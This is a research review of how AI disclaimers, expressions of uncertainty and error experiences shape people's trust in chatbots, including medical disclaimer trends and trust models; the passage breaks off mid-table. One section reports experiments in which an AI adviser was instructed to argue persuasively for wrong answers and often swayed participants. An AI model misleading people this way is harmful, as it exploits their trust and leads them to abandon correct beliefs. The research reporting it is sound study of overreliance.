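General notices that an AI can make mistakes have had little measurable effect on what people believe or do. Expressing doubt about a particular answer seems to work better. In the main experiment on this, people who read "I'm not sure, but..." accepted fewer wrong answers and still accepted most of the right ones. The disclaimer that a chatbot isn't a doctor has almost disappeared from many chatbots' medical answers.

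A warning makes people rely on AI more wisely only if it discourages them from following wrong answers more than right ones. If it made Ana, from the earlier example, follow a tenth fewer answers of each kind, she would avoid 7 wrong answers but lose 24 right ones. Few experiments measure both effects. In most experiments, the AI's text was entirely right or mostly wrong, or the question had no right answer.

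### Notices that AI can make mistakes

Before the sunscreen experiment, the same German team ran another in October 2023, with 508 people. Everyone read the same chatbot conversation about nanoparticles. Half also read a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality. The notice made no significant difference to how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Those who read it rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, but this was below the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count.

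The information in that conversation was correct, so finding it less credible would have been a mistake. The experiment therefore can't show whether the notice would protect anyone from an error.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, studied decisions rather than ratings. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each written to include signs of two diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback credited to ChatGPT argued for the other, and the student could switch. Some students also saw ChatGPT's usual warning, displayed prominently. Students who saw the warning switched 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

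The paper's title is more definite than its data justify. The confidence interval is so wide that the warning could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice an average weight of only 0.15, half the figure from an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking, so a warning had little room to lower it. Because the cases were ambiguous, neither switching nor staying was clearly a mistake.

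In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT's warning on a text meant to mislead. They had ChatGPT write a one-sided article supporting trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. In their first experiment, 603 Americans read either this article or an unrelated one. They then rated how much they trusted AI-generated information in general and agreed with claims such as that these tax cuts would benefit all of society.

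The misleading article made people agree more with such claims. Adding the disclaimer "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." after the article did not significantly change their agreement or their trust in AI.

Another group first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems pick up human biases and sometimes produce false claims. The warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but the article influenced them about as much as it influenced people who had read no warning. The researchers suggest that readers may have become suspicious but not known enough economics to see what was wrong with the argument.

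The effect of a disclaimer may also depend on people's political views. Spearing and colleagues describe an experiment by Kreps and colleagues with a disclaimer that a news story might be misleading and AI-generated. The disclaimer made a story less credible to Democrats when it suited their politics, and to Republicans when it did not suit theirs.

### Reminders inside the conversation

A reminder inside the answer is harder to overlook than a line under the chat box. Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, tested such reminders with 199 students in a university database course in Canada. The students answered a difficult multiple-choice question alone and could then revise their answer with help from a chatbot tutor based on GPT-4. For some students, every reply ended with a reminder that the tutor had limitations and that they should check what it had written.

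The tutor handled the question badly. After using it, students' average score fell by 0.10 marks out of 1, yet their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Scores fell by 0.05 marks among students who saw the reminders and by 0.14 among those who didn't. This difference is the most encouraging result for general reminders, but it falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

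Students who saw reminders also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22. Bo and colleagues suggest that the reminders may have prompted them to explain themselves more fully. Alternatively, the reminders may simply have made students less willing to change their answers, which would have helped with this question but lost them marks on a question the tutor got right.

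Blanchard and colleagues describe a larger experiment, published in 2025 by Jessica Bo and two co-authors, that can help distinguish between these possibilities. The 400 participants got advice from a language model on logic problems from a law school admission test, or on estimating quantities in pictures. One version of the advice came with a permanent disclaimer. Another highlighted the words the model generated with the least certainty, and a third only implied the answer, so people had to work it out.

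All three versions reduced overreliance in at least some of the conditions tested, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after wrongly relying on the model or wrongly ignoring it. The highlighting was more specific than the disclaimer, so being specific is evidently not enough. The classroom reminders may have worked the same way, by making students more cautious about all advice.

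### Descriptions of where a system fails

Some warnings describe the kinds of question a system tends to get wrong. For example, a developer might warn users that its chatbot confuses drugs with similar names. Blanchard and colleagues report that Cabrera and colleagues tried this approach in 2023 with three kinds of task. People who read descriptions of the AI's weak points caught more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately.

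This is one of the few warnings that seem to have improved people's choices rather than just making them more cautious. But it works only if the developer knows where the system fails and the failures follow a pattern people can recognise. Blanchard and colleagues also found no study that compared how closely people check error-prone content with how closely they check safer content. So it isn't clear whether a warning about dosages, for example, would make people check dosages more closely or make them warier of everything.

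Describing a system's limits can also raise trust in it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people in the UK rated 15 predictions by an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each participant first saw one of five introductions to the AI. The fullest one showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's prediction a lot.

People who saw an introduction with a warning and examples of confident and unconfident predictions trusted the AI's predictions about 6 points more, out of 100, than people who saw no examples. The warning may not be the reason, because people who saw the examples without it did not trust the AI significantly less than people who saw both. The warning did not make people noticeably more suspicious.

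The researchers also conclude that the cases people happened to see mattered much more than the introduction. They measured the gap between each person's trust and the AI's actual performance. On average, the set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in this gap, and the introductions added about 3%. But part of this difference comes from how the gap is calculated. If everyone rated their trust at 70 regardless of what they saw, people would look well calibrated if the AI was right in 70% of their cases, but not if it was right in 50%. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introductions added 5.4%.

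The classroom experiment had a similar result. Some students first read a description of what the tutor was for and what it would refuse to do. Reading it made them expect more help from the tutor, and their opinion of the tutor fell further than other students' after they used it. Even an honest description of a product's purpose and limits may partly serve to advertise it.

### Doubt about a particular answer

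*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of expressing doubt in individual answers. In September 2023, 404 people in the US answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Most also saw an answer to each question from "AI system A", which was a lightly edited response from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

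In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt. One group saw first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and the other saw impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems...". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the doubt was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

People in the first-person group agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw no expressions of doubt. They also answered more questions correctly, 72.8% compared with 63.9%. Impersonal doubt had smaller, non-significant effects in the same direction. People with no AI did about as well as the first-person group, answering 74.2% correctly.

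An exploratory analysis separates the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. (All of these figures are estimates from statistical models, so the columns don't average exactly to the overall results.)

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI, never expressing doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
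| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83.1% | 48.0% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, more people rejected its wrong answers, and accuracy fell by only 3 percentage points when its answers were right. Impersonal doubt raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by about 12 when the AI was right. The difference between the two wordings could be due to chance, and even with first-person doubt, people did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

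The AI's random expressions of doubt probably made people more accurate by sending them to better sources. People without the AI reported searching the internet for 92.9% of the questions, compared with 19.1% for people whose AI never expressed doubt. Within the first-person group, people searched for 34.1% of questions when the AI sounded unsure and 23.0% when it sounded sure. The AI was right only half the time, so almost anything that made people use other sources would have helped.

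That benefit might not carry over to a better chatbot. If a chatbot is right 19 times in 20 and expresses doubt at random, people will mostly be checking answers that were already right. Checking can also fail, as in the search experiment described earlier, where many websites repeated the chatbot's mistakes. Doubt should be more useful if it reflects the model's confidence, as in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, but Kim's team did not test this.

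People were also less willing to use the system when it expressed doubt in the first person. Their average willingness fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, although they rated the system as no less trustworthy. A company that adds such wording may therefore find that people use its product less, including when it would have helped them.

The most specific warning is a correction, which points out that a particular text is wrong. Spearing and colleagues tested one in their second experiment, with 620 people. After reading another misleading article on trickle-down economics, some participants saw a 77-word note stating that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading. The note also summarized the main criticisms of the theory.

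The correction reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. A general warning about AI, now longer and placed before the article, reduced it by 0.25, which was not statistically significant. The two effects did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that corrections work better than general warnings. Only people who got both held views statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had not read the misleading article. But someone has to know that a text is wrong before they can correct it, and people usually ask a chatbot for help because they don't know the answer.

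### Why general notices do so little

Many people don't take in the notices. In the German experiment, 55% of participants failed a question about whether they had been told anything about the chatbot's data sources. But excluding them did not substantially change the results, so inattention can't be the whole explanation.

Familiarity may matter more in everyday use. The disclaimer under ChatGPT's chat box is the same whether someone asks about a recipe or a drug interaction, and regular users have seen it hundreds of times. Bo and colleagues warn that even their reminders might lose their effect over time. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this, so their results may overestimate how well a notice works after a year.

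Some people already doubt the AI as much as a disclaimer is meant to make them. This may explain the result with the medical students, who gave ChatGPT's advice little weight anyway. Others may read a disclaimer as a legal formality. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI expressed doubt, most thought it had trouble answering that particular question, but a few thought it was avoiding liability or following rules about medical advice. A disclaimer repeated under every answer seems more likely to look like a formality.

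The most convincing explanation, though, is that a general notice doesn't help people decide which answers to check. The woman with high blood pressure sees the same line under a right answer about ibuprofen as under a wrong one. She can check everything, which removes much of the reason to ask a chatbot, or she can rely on other signs, such as how confidently the answer is worded. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, and that warnings about specific weaknesses look more promising. They add that a company may undo its own disclaimer by advertising the product as reliable.

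Their conclusion rests mostly on comparisons between separate studies, which used different tasks and AI systems. In the experiment that tested a disclaimer and highlighting side by side, neither generally improved people's choices. A warning that points to part of an answer probably helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones and people have an easy way to check the answer. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones.

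There is still a case for general notices. They cost almost nothing, the classroom result suggests they might prevent some mistakes, and most of the experiments that found no effect were too small or too insensitive to rule out a modest one. The German notice also did little to reduce people's trust in correct information. Reading that a chatbot "can make mistakes" may tell something new to a person who has never used one and assumes it looks everything up, though these experiments did not test first-time users separately. The stronger objection is that a company might assume a notice has solved the problem.

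### Medical disclaimers have mostly disappeared

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted how often language models said they weren't qualified to give medical advice. They asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek 500 medical questions based on real internet searches, asking each one three times.

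| Year of the model's release | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The researchers tested all the models in early 2025, so the table compares older and newer models rather than what people saw in each year. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2024 figure depends heavily on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. If that figure weights the nine 2024 models equally, the other eight averaged only about 1.3%, so disclaimers had nearly disappeared from them.

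Disclaimers were never common in answers to the kind of question the woman with high blood pressure asked. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but in only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions.

The paper also reports that the share of answers about medical images, such as X-rays, that included disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match the paper's own breakdown. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers in 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and in about a quarter of those about mammograms and skin photographs, and the average across the four models from 2025 comes to about 10%. Disclaimers on images did become rarer, but probably by much less than reported.

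These figures also don't cover everything a user sees. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, because it doesn't describe the model's own limits. They used the developers' interfaces rather than the public websites, so they would have missed any permanent notice under the chat box.

The researchers could not establish why the disclaimers disappeared. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, an article for MIT Technology Review, O'Donnell reports that the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn thinks removing them makes people worry less about false medical advice and so use the product more. The experiments on general notices give little sign that removing one would raise trust much, but companies may believe it would. Alternatively, developers may see less need for disclaimers as their models improve. Among the models tested on images,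 the more accurate ones included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), but newer models are also more accurate, so the correlation could reflect any change over the same period.

Sharma and colleagues recommend including a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapting it to how serious the question is. None of the experiments tested the sentence "I am not a doctor", but nothing in them suggests that putting it back into every answer would help people notice errors. Adapting the disclaimer has better support, provided the wording also changes with how likely the answer is to be wrong.

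Disclaimers were still rare in most models in late 2026. *Curbside Chatbots* (November 2026) covers 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. Only 11% included a statement that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. This is higher than the 0.97% another study found for models from 2025, but it doesn't show that disclaimers are coming back, because the two studies asked different questions and detected disclaimers differently. The average is also misleading, because 21 of the models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. There was no clear pattern by company or model generation.

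*DistressBench* (2026), an October test of how 25 models respond to people in a crisis, found a similar pattern. The typical model met only 8.3% of the criteria for disclaimers, its lowest score in the seven areas tested, but one model met 84.6%. This gap suggests that disclaimers depend on developers' choices and don't simply disappear as models improve.

Advice to see a professional, by contrast, is very common. In *Curbside Chatbots*, it appeared in 95% of answers when the question came from a patient or caregiver and in 66% when the same case came from a clinician. This advice is more useful than a bare disclaimer because it gives people a next step. But when nearly every answer includes it, patients can't use it to tell which answers most need a second opinion.

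## How does trust change as a person uses a system?

People tend to rely on a chatbot from the first conversation, and rely on it less once they learn it has been wrong. If nobody tells them, their reliance hardly changes, even when the chatbot has been wrong every time. Most of this evidence comes from single sessions, so we know much less about how reliance changes over months of use.

### Do people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err?

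The best-known evidence that they do is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three studies, people predicted how well real business school students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions, and people's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the states.

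Before the main task, each participant saw the results of the model's practice forecasts, a person's, both or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or the person's would determine their bonus. In one study the person was an earlier participant, and in the others participants chose between the model's forecasts and their own.

In all four studies that compared the two groups, people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not. This included people who had seen both the model's and the person's results, even though 83% of them had seen the model beat the person. Seeing a person's errors did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the person.

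Confidence ratings from the first study help explain this. People who had not seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with about 2.6 for people who had. People also rated their confidence in their own forecasts at about 2.6, whatever they had seen. Across the studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the person chose the person.

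People may not abandon a chatbot as readily. The participants learned after every practice forecast how far off the model had been, and since nobody can predict a student's career exactly, they saw errors constantly. They also had to rely entirely on one source or the other. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly, and chatbot users can always change an answer before acting on it. A chatbot can also argue for its answer, unlike a statistical formula.

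### Five conversations with one adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, published by Cameron Jones and colleagues in November 2026, reports four experiments on repeated conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. They got about half right.

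Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right for some participants, right half the time for others, and always wrong for the rest. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows the percentage of participants who switched to the adviser's answer after the fifth conversation, grouped by how often the adviser had been right in the first four. In the "feedback" rows, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

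| Experiment | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: AI, feedback | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: Human, feedback | 51% | 45% | not tested |

People followed a reliable AI much more than an unreliable one when they received feedback, but without feedback the AI's record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the consistently wrong AI persuaded 48% of people and the consistently right one persuaded 38%, but that gap could easily be chance.

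For the last conversation in the third experiment, the researchers picked the question that each participant had been most confidently right about, so the adviser was always wrong. The 67% figure therefore means that two thirds of the people whose adviser had been reliable gave up a correct answer, although they had been 95% sure of their answers on average. It is reasonable to trust an adviser that has been right four times out of four. But while adjusting trust to a system's record protects people from a bad system, it also leaves them more exposed to a good system's occasional mistakes.

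How sure people were beforehand explains much of the difference between the experiments. In the first two, where far more people switched, the last question was one the participant had been very unsure about, with an average confidence of 21–23%. In an analysis that pooled all four experiments, an AI arguing for a wrong answer had an 82% chance of persuading someone who was 50% sure of the right one, and a 60% chance if the person was 90% sure. When the AI argued for the right answer to someone who was wrong, the same increase in confidence lowered its chance only from 83% to 77%.

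Confidence helps people keep correct beliefs, but participants were wrong 45% of the time when they said they were at least 90% sure of an answer, and people tend to ask chatbots about things they are unsure of. Participants who said they knew a lot about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

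People sometimes noticed that an answer was wrong without becoming warier of the adviser. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for a right answer, and 48% when it argued for a wrong one. Yet people who had resisted several wrong answers were no more likely to resist the last one. Even with feedback, people could keep relying on an AI after losing trust in it. In the first experiment, people rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong AI's advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% adopted its final answer. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because participants had been so unsure.

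### Is it the AI or the argument that people follow?

In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint giving the correct answer according to an AI labelled "LLM Assistant". Without feedback, 16–19% of them adopted its last answer, compared with 38–48% of people who had a conversation with the AI, so most of the AI's influence came from what it wrote in the conversation. However, the instructions described the hints' source as "an experimental AI assistant", which may have made it sound less authoritative than a familiar chatbot.

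The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them, people's final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human's 65%. The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, who had to defend whatever answer the researchers gave them. The AI, GPT-5, wrote messages about four times as long. Because the messages differed, the gap does not show that people favor advice simply because it comes from an AI.

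The researchers did not tell people whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Almost everyone who talked to the AI guessed correctly, but people with a human adviser were evenly split between guessing human and guessing AI. Those who thought their human adviser was an AI were about as likely to be persuaded as those who thought it was a human.

This experiment partly supports Dietvorst's claim that errors reduce trust in machines more than trust in people. The AI persuaded 90% of people when it had always been right and 55% when it had been wrong half the time. For human advisers, the drop was much smaller, from 51% to 45%. But the AI with the poor record was still about as persuasive as a human who had always been right, so people had not abandoned it. The human advisers may also have had less credibility to lose, since they often explained even correct answers badly.

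Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. Their first experiment clearly shows the loss. When people disagreed with an AI that was always wrong, they went with its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The evidence that people don't gain trust is weaker. In the fourth experiment, people went with the AI's answer in 83% of first disagreements, which left little room for an increase, and in 90% of the last ones when the AI had a perfect record. That increase was not significant, but the comparison was uneven because the AI was usually right in the first conversation and right only half the time in the last. A fairer comparison, which the researchers added afterwards, found a significant rise from 74% to 90%, so a good record probably does build some trust.

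The first three experiments used psychology students at one US university. The fourth used a broader group of US adults recruited online, but all of them got feedback, so the results without feedback come only from students. Nobody earned money for correct answers, and all five conversations took place in one session. The AI was also trying to persuade people, whereas an ordinary chatbot's mistakes are usually accidental and may be easier to spot. However, the always-wrong AI persuaded participants even though they had read a notice, like those under chat boxes, that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

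Everyday use shows people whether some of a chatbot's answers are right, but not all of them. A programmer often finds out within seconds that a chatbot's code doesn't run. The woman with high blood pressure takes paracetamol on a chatbot's advice and her headache goes away, but she doesn't learn whether ibuprofen would have been unsafe. People therefore probably learn how far to trust a chatbot faster with code than with medicines, though these experiments did not compare the two.

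### A simple model of trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe mathematically how trust might change with each success and failure. Their model keeps two running totals for each person, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Predicted trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share that is good:

trust = α / (α + β)

The model represents a person's trust as a beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability over the values from 0 to 1. The average of this distribution is α/(α + β). Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. These two amounts and the starting values of α and β differ from person to person. For most people, a failure adds more to β than a success adds to α.

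Suppose a user starts with α = 8 and β = 2, a success counts as 1 and a failure counts as 3.

| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After one failure | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| After four more successes | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| After twelve successes | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |

One failure lowers trust by 18 points out of 100, and it takes twelve successes to restore it. Trust of 80 requires four units of good experience (α) for every unit of bad (β), so a failure that adds 3 to β needs 12 added to α.

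As a person gains experience with a system, each failure lowers their trust less. A long-time user with α = 80 and β = 20 also has trust of 0.80, but one failure lowers it only to 0.78. She still needs twelve successes to return to 0.80.

The model also gives the level at which trust eventually settles. If a system succeeds with probability r, and successes and failures count as s and f, then over many uses trust approaches

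rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

With the same weights, a system that is right 90% of the time ends up with trust of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. One that is right 80% of the time ends up at 0.57. So if people count failures more heavily than successes, even endless accurate feedback leaves them trusting a system less than its success rate would justify. They match only if both count equally. (This assumes that a trust rating of 0.9 means expecting the system to be right 90% of the time, which may not be how people use such scales.)

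Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking their cameras for threats. The drones flagged possible threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The researchers fitted the model to a person's first ten ratings and updated it with every tenth rating after that. Its predictions were typically off by 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two earlier models.

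The model did not fit everyone. Most people's trust moved with the drones' performance and then settled, as the model predicts, but some people's trust kept swinging up and down, and a few reported almost no trust throughout. An average over everyone would describe none of these patterns well.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that people know at once whether the system succeeded, so it needs another rule for when they don't. If people count every answer they can't check as a success, four wrong answers raise trust from 0.80 to 0.86, just as four right ones do. If they ignore those answers, trust stays at 0.80. Either rule would explain why the always-right and always-wrong AIs were equally persuasive in the second experiment by Jones and colleagues. Ignoring unchecked answers fits better, because the AI's success rate did not systematically change from one conversation to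 the next.

The model also treats all failures alike, but people react differently to an error if the system has expressed low confidence. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and a confidence percentage. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the outcome. The questions were about invented subjects so that nobody could look up the answers.

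One group saw an AI that was right about 70% of the time and, throughout, generally displayed lower confidence when it was wrong. These people saw roughly 18 wrong answers, each of which should have reduced trust according to Guo and Yang's model, yet they soon bet more than they had at the start. A second group saw the same kind of AI, except that it answered questions 11 to 15 incorrectly with high confidence. Their bets averaged 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the first group, and they judged the answers correctly 78% of the time instead of 89%.

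In a third group, the AI was right on those five questions but displayed low confidence. This also reduced bets, but by less. The model cannot explain this drop either, because it assumes that a success can only raise trust.

Smaller bets mainly mean that people were no longer sure how to interpret the AI's confidence figures, not that they trusted its answers less. People could also bet that an answer was wrong, so someone who fully trusted the figures could bet 10 cents against an answer with 20% confidence.

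Another experiment varied the number of confident errors people saw. One error lowered bets by about half a cent, which could be chance. Five lowered them by 1.4 cents, and more than five did not lower them further. People who had seen five errors bet an average of 5.4 cents soon afterwards, against 6.6 cents for people who had seen none. They were still betting less after question 40 (5.3 cents against 6.8), although by then their judgement had recovered and they were assessing answers almost as accurately (90% against 92%).

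The loss of trust spread to other subjects. When the AI made confident errors on only one of two types of question, maths or trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Some spillover is sensible if one system answers both. But it could make people underuse a chatbot for tasks it does well, for example if they stop trusting it to edit a letter because it got a sum wrong.

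### When the error comes, and how bad it is

In Guo and Yang's model, the order of successes and failures doesn't affect the final level of trust. Trust is α / (α + β). In this example, α starts at 8 and β at 2, each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 3 to β. After thirteen successes and one failure, trust is 21 / 26, or 0.81, whether the failure comes first or last.

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested this with 364 people. Each person looked at 14 images that an AI had classified, in the role of either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. The AI made either no mistakes or one false alarm, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The false alarm came first, last or somewhere in between. Other people had already rated how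 severe each possible mistake was.

Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. The average was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

Severe mistakes at the end clearly reduced trust only in the military role, where trust was 0.85 points lower than among people who saw no mistake. None of the differences in the social media role were significant. Each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, so the experiment could have missed smaller effects. When the researchers left out the people who saw no mistakes, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

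Participants gave their rating right after the last image, so the experiment can't show whether a late mistake would still matter a day later, or after the AI had a chance to recover from it. Freel and colleagues describe two earlier robot experiments with conflicting results about timing. In one, failures at the end of a task reduced trust the most, and in the other, severe errors at the start did.

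Giving severe failures more weight would make the model fit these results better, but it still couldn't explain an effect of timing. To do that, it would have to give recent experiences more weight than older ones. But then it would also predict that people forgive old errors quickly, and in the betting game they were still cautious dozens of questions later. Perhaps five confident errors in a row convince people that a system is unsound, while one early mistake among correct answers looks like a slip.

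People don't always trust an AI more after seeing it succeed, either. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a simulated human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course and an AI assistant caught the mistake. This lowered people's trust in the adviser, but they trusted the AI no more than people who had seen no mistake. The participants dealt with the adviser and only watched the AI, so they may have seen catching the error as part of the adviser's job. Each person also had only one session, which left little time to build trust in the AI.

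### Months of use

The available studies fall well short of showing how trust develops over months. Researchers would need to follow the same people for that long and record both what they ask and whether the answers are right.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German institute over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% (11 of 21 people) in the first survey to 95.7% (22 of 23) in the third. The second survey had 36 respondents. People joined and left between surveys, so some of the increase could come from keen users joining. The researchers ran no significance tests and describe the results as exploratory. People may also use a tool more because it saves time or because their colleagues use it, so the rise in daily use doesn't necessarily mean that trust rose.

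The surveys included four maths problems that participants could use ChatGPT to solve. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest, the share of people who believed their solution was correct was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who got it right. Regular use had evidently not taught these people to recognise a wrong answer to such a problem. But there was no comparison group without AI, and people can be overconfident about hard maths problems without using a chatbot.

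*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a larger survey, which asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their past experience with hallucinations, which are false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. Of the 187 who had used a chatbot, 68% said they had come across hallucinations themselves. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small drop and 31% a significant loss.

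Those answers are hard to interpret as changes over time. People who report no change may have been sceptical from the start, or may not have noticed many errors. Some of those who reported a significant loss of trust had never heard of hallucinations and seem to have lost it during the survey, when they saw an example. Learning about an error from a survey or the news may also affect people differently from finding one in an answer they have used.

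About one respondent in nine described adjusting their trust to what was at stake. One person relied heavily on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases, but said they would never trust it on important, complex questions outside their own knowledge. This is sensible because it limits the harm from errors people can't detect, but it works only if they recognise which questions are important. The woman with the headache might think she is asking an everyday question and not realise that her blood pressure tablets make it more serious.

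## What does news of an AI failure do to trust?

People who read that one AI system has failed tend to expect other AI systems to fail too. They generalise less when the mistake is a human official's. This evidence comes from experiments in which people read a short text and answered questions straight afterwards. Whether publicised failures lower trust outside experiments, and for how long, is much less certain. Polls after the AI incidents of 2026 found plenty of worry, but they can't show how much of it the incidents caused.

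### From one state's algorithm to another's

The main evidence comes from *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), which reports 13 studies with 3,724 people. In the first, 205 Americans read an article based on a real news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy. Arkansas had cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Half the participants read that an algorithm had recalculated her hours, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

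The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a gap of 0.36 standard deviations. Two more studies of other kinds of benefits found almost the same gap. One used a sample that matched the US population. The other used people who had trained or worked in computing and high technology, so the effect isn't limited to people who know little about software.

However, these studies had no group that read about no failure at all. To show that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, researchers would need four averages:

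extra generalisation = (AI rating after news − AI rating without news) − (person rating after news − person rating without news)

Longoni and colleagues measured the two ratings only after the news. Suppose that people who had read nothing would have given the Kentucky algorithm 5.0 and the Kentucky official 4.5, and that the article raised both by 0.3. The gap afterwards would be 0.5, even though the news had the same effect on both ratings. This is realistic because, as described earlier, people tend to prefer humans to AI for tasks that seem to need personal treatment, and deciding how much care a disabled woman needs is surely one of those.

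A later study deals with part of this problem. It told 403 people that a state review had found most of Michigan's unemployment benefit calculations to be wrong, then asked them about Arkansas. Some participants also read that different states use different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. This note removed most of the gap, though it should have made no difference if people simply disliked algorithms. Another study asked 304 people about a second algorithm that would only assist the person making the final decision.

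| What people read about | Another algorithm will fail (1–7) | Another person will fail (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
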